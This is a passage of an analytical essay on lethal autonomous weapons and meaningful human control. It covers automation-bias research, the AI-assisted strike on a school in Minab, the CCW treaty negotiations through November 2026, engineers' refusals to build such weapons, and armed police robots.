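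Roff thought the phrase "human in the loop" obscures all this. Britain's defence ministry jokes about an "empty hangar problem", in which officers open a hangar and find that the aircraft has gone to war on its own. That won't happen, because people will always decide to use these systems. Every weapon has a human in the loop if the loop is the whole process of planning a campaign and choosing targets, but there may be none if it runs only from the trigger to the explosion. Roff preferred to ask what task the person has handed to the machine, how large the task is, and how much the person knew beforehand. The longer the gap between launch and attack, the more can change on the ground, and the easier it is for the commander to say that nobody intended the result.

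### Is approval the same as control?

Many armies now use software that recommends targets and leaves the decision to a person. The usual worry is automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system more than its accuracy warrants. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds per picture to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice from either an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer.

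In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the public. These percentages understate the problem because they include trials in which the AI was right. Kahn and colleagues estimated that when the advice was wrong, cadets followed it 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%, after adjusting for differences between the groups.

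They also reported that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, which would suggest that distrust is the bigger problem, but that figure is doubtful. It counts people who didn't switch, and the number of trials is almost exactly the total number of easier rounds with AI advice. So it seems to include many people who already had the right answer.

The cadets' results count somewhat against Asaro's worry, since they suggest that trained people can resist a machine's mistakes. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser had undergone extensive testing as when it was still in testing, so they paid attention to how far it deserved their trust. But every participant made a judgement before seeing the advice, which is much closer to the arrangement Asaro recommended than to the operator with the light and the button, who sees the machine's choice first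 and may never form an independent view. Earlier research that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people make more of these errors with a system that is consistently very accurate, so better software could make a reviewer's approval less meaningful.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a missile strike hit a primary school in the city of Minab. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, 123 of them children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Air Force Times reported that the school had been inside the base's perimeter until a wall appeared sometime between 2013 and 2016.

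American forces were using Palantir's Maven Smart System. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Maven combines radar signals, satellite images and other data into one picture of the battlefield, and suggests which unit should strike a target and with what. Kahn and colleagues note that twenty people in an American corps using Maven had earlier matched the performance of a targeting cell that needed more than two thousand in the Iraq war.

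Accounts of what went wrong at Minab differ. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that human error, rather than new technology, had probably caused the strike. Former military officials said much the same to Albergotti (2026) for *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. The base had probably been on a target list the military had built over decades, and analysts had missed the school's new walls and separate entrance in satellite images. Albergotti thought that AI might have caught the mistake. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing the Los Angeles Times, adds that an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but others missed the note.

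Bloomberg later reported that Maven had played a larger part, citing people involved in the Pentagon's internal review. According to EconoTimes' summary of that report, military records still listed the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility, Maven recommended the site as a target, and some staff at US Central Command trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Specialists in civilian harm never assessed the site. Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered or carried out the attack, and retired general David Petraeus said he believed a person made the final decision. The Pentagon had not published its findings by late October.

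These accounts conflict less than their headlines suggest. An old record was wrong, the software may have passed the error on, and the people who should have caught it didn't. The accounts differ on how much those people's trust in Maven mattered. On the public evidence, this was AI-assisted targeting, not an autonomous attack. Whether the approval was more than a button press depends on how long the reviewers had and what else they could see, and both remain unclear.

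The UN mission concluded that the school was the intended point of impact. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. The US government rejected the findings. The officials who spoke in March blamed people rather than the machine, so they didn't use the excuse Asaro had predicted at NYU. But "human error" spread over a decades-old list and thousands of analysts doesn't identify anyone who should answer for it either. This supports Leveringhaus's doubt that the problem is specific to autonomous weapons.

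### Horgan's objection

Through an imaginary AI assistant, John Horgan complained in Scientific American that killer robots were a distraction. He pointed out that the United States and its allies had killed thousands of civilians with drones, rockets, bombs and bullets since the attacks of September 2001, and asked about the ethics of that. He then wondered whether the complaint was a category error. The objection has some force, because an army could obey a ban on autonomous weapons and still kill as many civilians as before.

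Asaro could reply that campaigning against future weapons doesn't stop anyone from investigating present killings, and that the two subjects have since merged. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, found that civilian harm in Somalia rose when the American military introduced Maven there, with no evidence that the software reduced it. The rise doesn't prove that Maven caused it, but these were the kind of deaths Horgan had in mind, and AI was already part of the targeting.

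Meaningful human control applies to more than robots. If Petraeus is right, a treaty banning only weapons that fire without a person's decision would not have covered the strike on Minab. A rule requiring somebody to examine each target properly before an attack would have, and it might have led someone to notice the school.

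## What happened to the treaty he called for?

States have not begun negotiating the treaty Asaro called for. At a conference in Geneva in November 2026, they gave a group of experts two more years to draft a text and did not decide whether it would be legally binding.

### What Asaro wanted to ban

Asaro said the treaty would ban only weapons that took over the decision to attack, and he was willing to discuss exceptions for missile defences. An army could still use software to fly its drones, to steer a missile towards a target that someone had chosen, or to warn a soldier that a target looked like a civilian.

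He also suggested that a treaty could avoid the long argument over what "autonomous" means by requiring states to show that a person controls each attack. A government that bought a new missile would have to explain who decides to use it and what that person knows about the target, but diplomats wouldn't need to agree on how sophisticated its software is. This seems sensible, since any technical threshold would soon be out of date. But it makes the meaning of "an attack" much more important, and governments that want these weapons would probably argue over that definition instead.

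### Ten years of talks

States held three informal meetings under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, one each year from 2014 to 2016. Delegates could discuss autonomous weapons but not decide anything.

The open letter that AI researchers published in July 2015 had added to the pressure for a treaty. Its signatories wanted a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control, mainly because they feared an arms race. Unlike nuclear bombs, such weapons need no rare materials, so the signatories expected that if one major power built them, others would follow and cheap copies would reach terrorists and dictators. Asaro supported the letter in an article, but its argument differs from his, since someone could accept all of it and still think it permissible for a machine to decide to kill.

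In November 2016 campaigners hoped that states would set up formal expert talks and that these would lead to treaty negotiations. States agreed to the talks at the convention's five-yearly review conference, held from 12 to 16 December. The first decision in the United Nations' *Final Document of the Fifth Review Conference* (2016) created a Group of Governmental Experts, which first met in November 2017. In 2019 the group agreed on eleven guiding principles, including that responsibility cannot pass to a machine. The next review conference, in 2021, ended without a mandate to negotiate.

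In 2023 members asked the group for "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The group's Dutch chair produced a draft and revised it from session to session. In September 2025 Brazil said on behalf of 42 countries that the draft was a good enough basis for negotiations, and a year later more than 70 countries agreed.

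The UN General Assembly also took up the subject in 2023. It decides by majority, so no single state can block a resolution, but its resolutions aren't binding. In November 2025 its disarmament committee backed work towards future negotiations by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. On 29 October 2026 the committee called on the convention's members to start negotiating, by 163 votes to 5, with 9 abstentions. The United States, Russia, North Korea, Israel and Belarus voted against, and China abstained. The United States had voted for the first resolution in 2023.

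The expert group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026. According to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news article, the report describes an autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and attack targets without an operator's intervention. It excludes cases where the people planning or carrying out an attack choose both the specific target and the timing. This is close to Asaro's view, since the exclusion doesn't cover an officer who picks out a car in the morning and leaves the timing of the strike to the weapon.

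The group also listed measures that armies should take to obey the law. They should keep these weapons under responsible human command, limit the types of target and the area and duration of an operation, be able to stop the weapon where feasible, and guard against automation bias.

The International Committee of the Red Cross complained that the group had only restated general principles and had agreed on no prohibitions. It wanted a ban on autonomous weapons whose behaviour nobody can predict and on those that target people, with restrictions on the rest. The ban on unpredictable weapons had wide support in the group but didn't make it into the final text. Even the Red Cross's proposal is weaker than Asaro's. It might allow an autonomous weapon that attacked tanks in an empty desert, while Asaro's 2012 article would require a person to decide on each use of force.

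### The Geneva conference of November 2026

The seventh review conference opened on 16 November. In a video message, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked delegates to move towards a binding agreement with "clear prohibitions and restrictions" (Global Issues, *Guterres calls for a legally binding instrument for ‘killer robots'*, 2026). He had set 2026 as the deadline for launching negotiations.

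Governments had already submitted rival plans. The United States wanted a non-binding document and five years to work on it. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted a draft protocol within a year. A protocol is an addition to the convention that binds only the states that join it. A third proposal, for a protocol by 2028, had clear majority support early in the week, according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026).

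| Plan | What the experts would produce | Deadline | Meeting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029, report in 2031 | 10 days a year |
| Austria and six others | A new protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 days in 2027 |
| Majority proposal | A new protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 days a year |
| Adopted decision | An "instrument" of undecided legal force | Report in 2028 | 10 days a year |

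Jurist reported that the campaign counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one. The convention has 128 members, but it works by consensus, so a single objection can stop a decision. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day, and the members never adopted one.

By Thursday evening, the important parts of the majority proposal were in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark wording they haven't agreed on. Someone had suggested replacing "negotiate" with "consider and formulate", and "protocol" with "instrument or instruments". On Friday night, the states that wanted a treaty made more and more concessions to win over Russia and the United States. The protocol became an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At about two on Saturday morning, the text on the screen was a mandate to negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions",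 which left open its legal force.

Russia reportedly objected to that last phrase and to the word "negotiate". Its head of delegation is said to have insisted that Moscow had given no instructions to agree to any negotiations. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

Accounts differ on who blocked formal negotiations. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, wrote that Russia did, while CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) and Jurist blamed the United States as well. The final document doesn't name the objectors. Løvold gives the fullest account of the closed meetings, in a newsletter from the pro-treaty group Lex International. He reports that both countries weakened the text during the week but names only Russia as holding out at the end, which helps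 explain the disagreement. The United States had openly argued against a binding text, so it might well have objected if Russia hadn't.

Under the decision, the expert group must "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" on how the law of war applies to these weapons and how states should put it into practice. The group will also consider whether the law needs further development. It will meet for ten days a year, starting on 1 March 2027, and report to the members in 2028. Its report must recommend the instrument's legal form, including whether members should adopt it as a binding protocol. Since the group must agree on the report by consensus, any state that opposed a protocol this time can do so again.

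Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that it could be viewed less favourably, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). It is some progress, because the previous mandate covered only a list of elements and the new one covers the instrument itself. Løvold slightly overstated the result in writing that Russia and the United States got what they had sought, because the American plan would have ruled out a binding text and taken until 2031. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate".

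### The case against a treaty

Russia argued that the existing law of war already covers autonomous weapons. The United States argued in its paper that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits, and that autonomy, used well, could reduce the danger to civilians. It also thought a non-binding document would be easier to revise as technology changed, and that states could apply it without waiting for ratification.

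The argument that existing law is sufficient is partly right, because an army that sends a robot into a town when the robot can't tell civilians from soldiers is already breaking the law. But existing law doesn't clearly require a person to decide on each attack, so only someone who thinks that requirement unnecessary would find the law sufficient. Most governments in Geneva held that the laws of war were not written for automated targeting. The flexibility of a non-binding document also lets a government abandon it whenever it becomes inconvenient.

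Verification is a more practical difficulty. Inspecting the machines wouldn't show whether a person approves each attack, and a software update could quickly remove the need for approval. In 2013 Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, writing for the robot arms control committee that Asaro co-founded, proposed that armies keep a sealed record of each attack, including what the operator saw and decided. The army would give an international body a short code computed from the record. If investigators later asked for the record, they could detect any alteration because the code would no longer match.

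This would help enforce Asaro's idea that states should demonstrate human control, without forcing an army to publish its secrets after every strike. It would not reveal an attack the army never recorded, or establish whether the operator had thought about the target or just pressed the button. But a treaty can be useful without perfect verification. The convention's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers has no inspection system, and is usually cited as a case where states banned a weapon before anyone used it in war.

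Opponents also say that rivals wouldn't comply. Japan's government argued in 2024 that effective rules need the participation of the states with advanced technology. If Japan joined a protocol that China, Russia and North Korea stayed out of, it would give up weapons that its neighbours could keep. Asaro had answered this objection by citing the landmine and cluster bomb treaties, an argument that was more convincing in 2012 than it is now. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states moved to leave the landmine treaty because they feared Russia, which had never joined.

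The plan to negotiate outside the convention has the same problem. After Geneva, the Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026) called for taking the issue elsewhere. Willing states negotiated the landmine treaty on their own after talks under the same convention had produced only weak rules. The General Assembly could also open negotiations by majority vote, and Asaro made his case at an open informal meeting for its delegates in 2025. A treaty made outside the convention could be much stronger than anything Russia would accept, but it probably wouldn't bind the countries most likely to build the weapons.

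Those countries have made some promises of their own. After Donald Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks. In its account, China said only that AI should be "always under human control" and did not mention military decisions. "Involved" is also a weak word, because it covers an operator who presses a button whenever a light comes on.

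### Engineers who refuse

At NYU, Asaro had promised to discuss what scientists and engineers could do. Signing a letter is easy for them, but refusing to build something can be more effective. In 2018, thousands of Google employees demanded that the company leave Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Asaro, Lucy Suchman and Lilly Irani supported them in a Guardian article that May. Google decided not to renew the contract and promised not to build AI for weapons.

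The Pentagon found other contractors, and Maven grew into the targeting system that American forces used in Iran. Google dropped its promise in 2025. The protest kept one company out for a few years but didn't stop the programme, whereas a treaty would apply to every contractor in the countries that joined.

In February 2026, the US Department of War and Anthropic were in a dispute over the department's demand to use Claude, Anthropic's AI model, for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow two uses, fully autonomous weapons and the mass surveillance of Americans, and the department responded by declaring the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that current AI was not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, but that such weapons might one day be important for national defence. Asaro would have agreed with the refusal but not the reason,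 since he thought a person should make the decision to kill even if the machine were more reliable.

### The police

The convention governs weapons in armed conflict, so even a strict protocol would not stop a police force from buying an armed robot. Rules for war and policing can differ widely, as with tear gas, which the Chemical Weapons Convention bans as a method of warfare but lets police use on rioters.

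Asaro's 2016 paper on policing begins with the protest slogan "Hands up, don't shoot!" Engineers could probably train a robot to recognise raised hands, but it is much harder to build one that follows the legal rules on police force, which depend on whether somebody poses an immediate threat to another person. A man holding a dark object in a doorway might be about to shoot, or he might be showing the police his phone. An officer who isn't sure can talk to him, and may shoot in self-defence if he attacks. That justification doesn't apply to a robot, because it has no life to defend.

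Asaro asked researchers in human-robot interaction to stop designing robots that use violent or lethal force against people, and to consider laws against them. His request goes further than his proposal for war in one respect, because it would also cover a robot that a police officer controls remotely, like the one used in Dallas.

Human Rights Watch reached a similar view of autonomous weapons in *A Hazard to Human Rights*, a 2025 report that covered policing as well as war. Under human rights law, police may use lethal force only as a last resort to protect life, and Human Rights Watch doubted that a machine could judge when those conditions were met. It also warned that people might stay away from protests if they feared that armed machines were watching, and that biased data could make the machines more dangerous to some groups than others. It wants a treaty that also applies in peacetime,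 which would be easier to negotiate through the General Assembly than under a convention about war.
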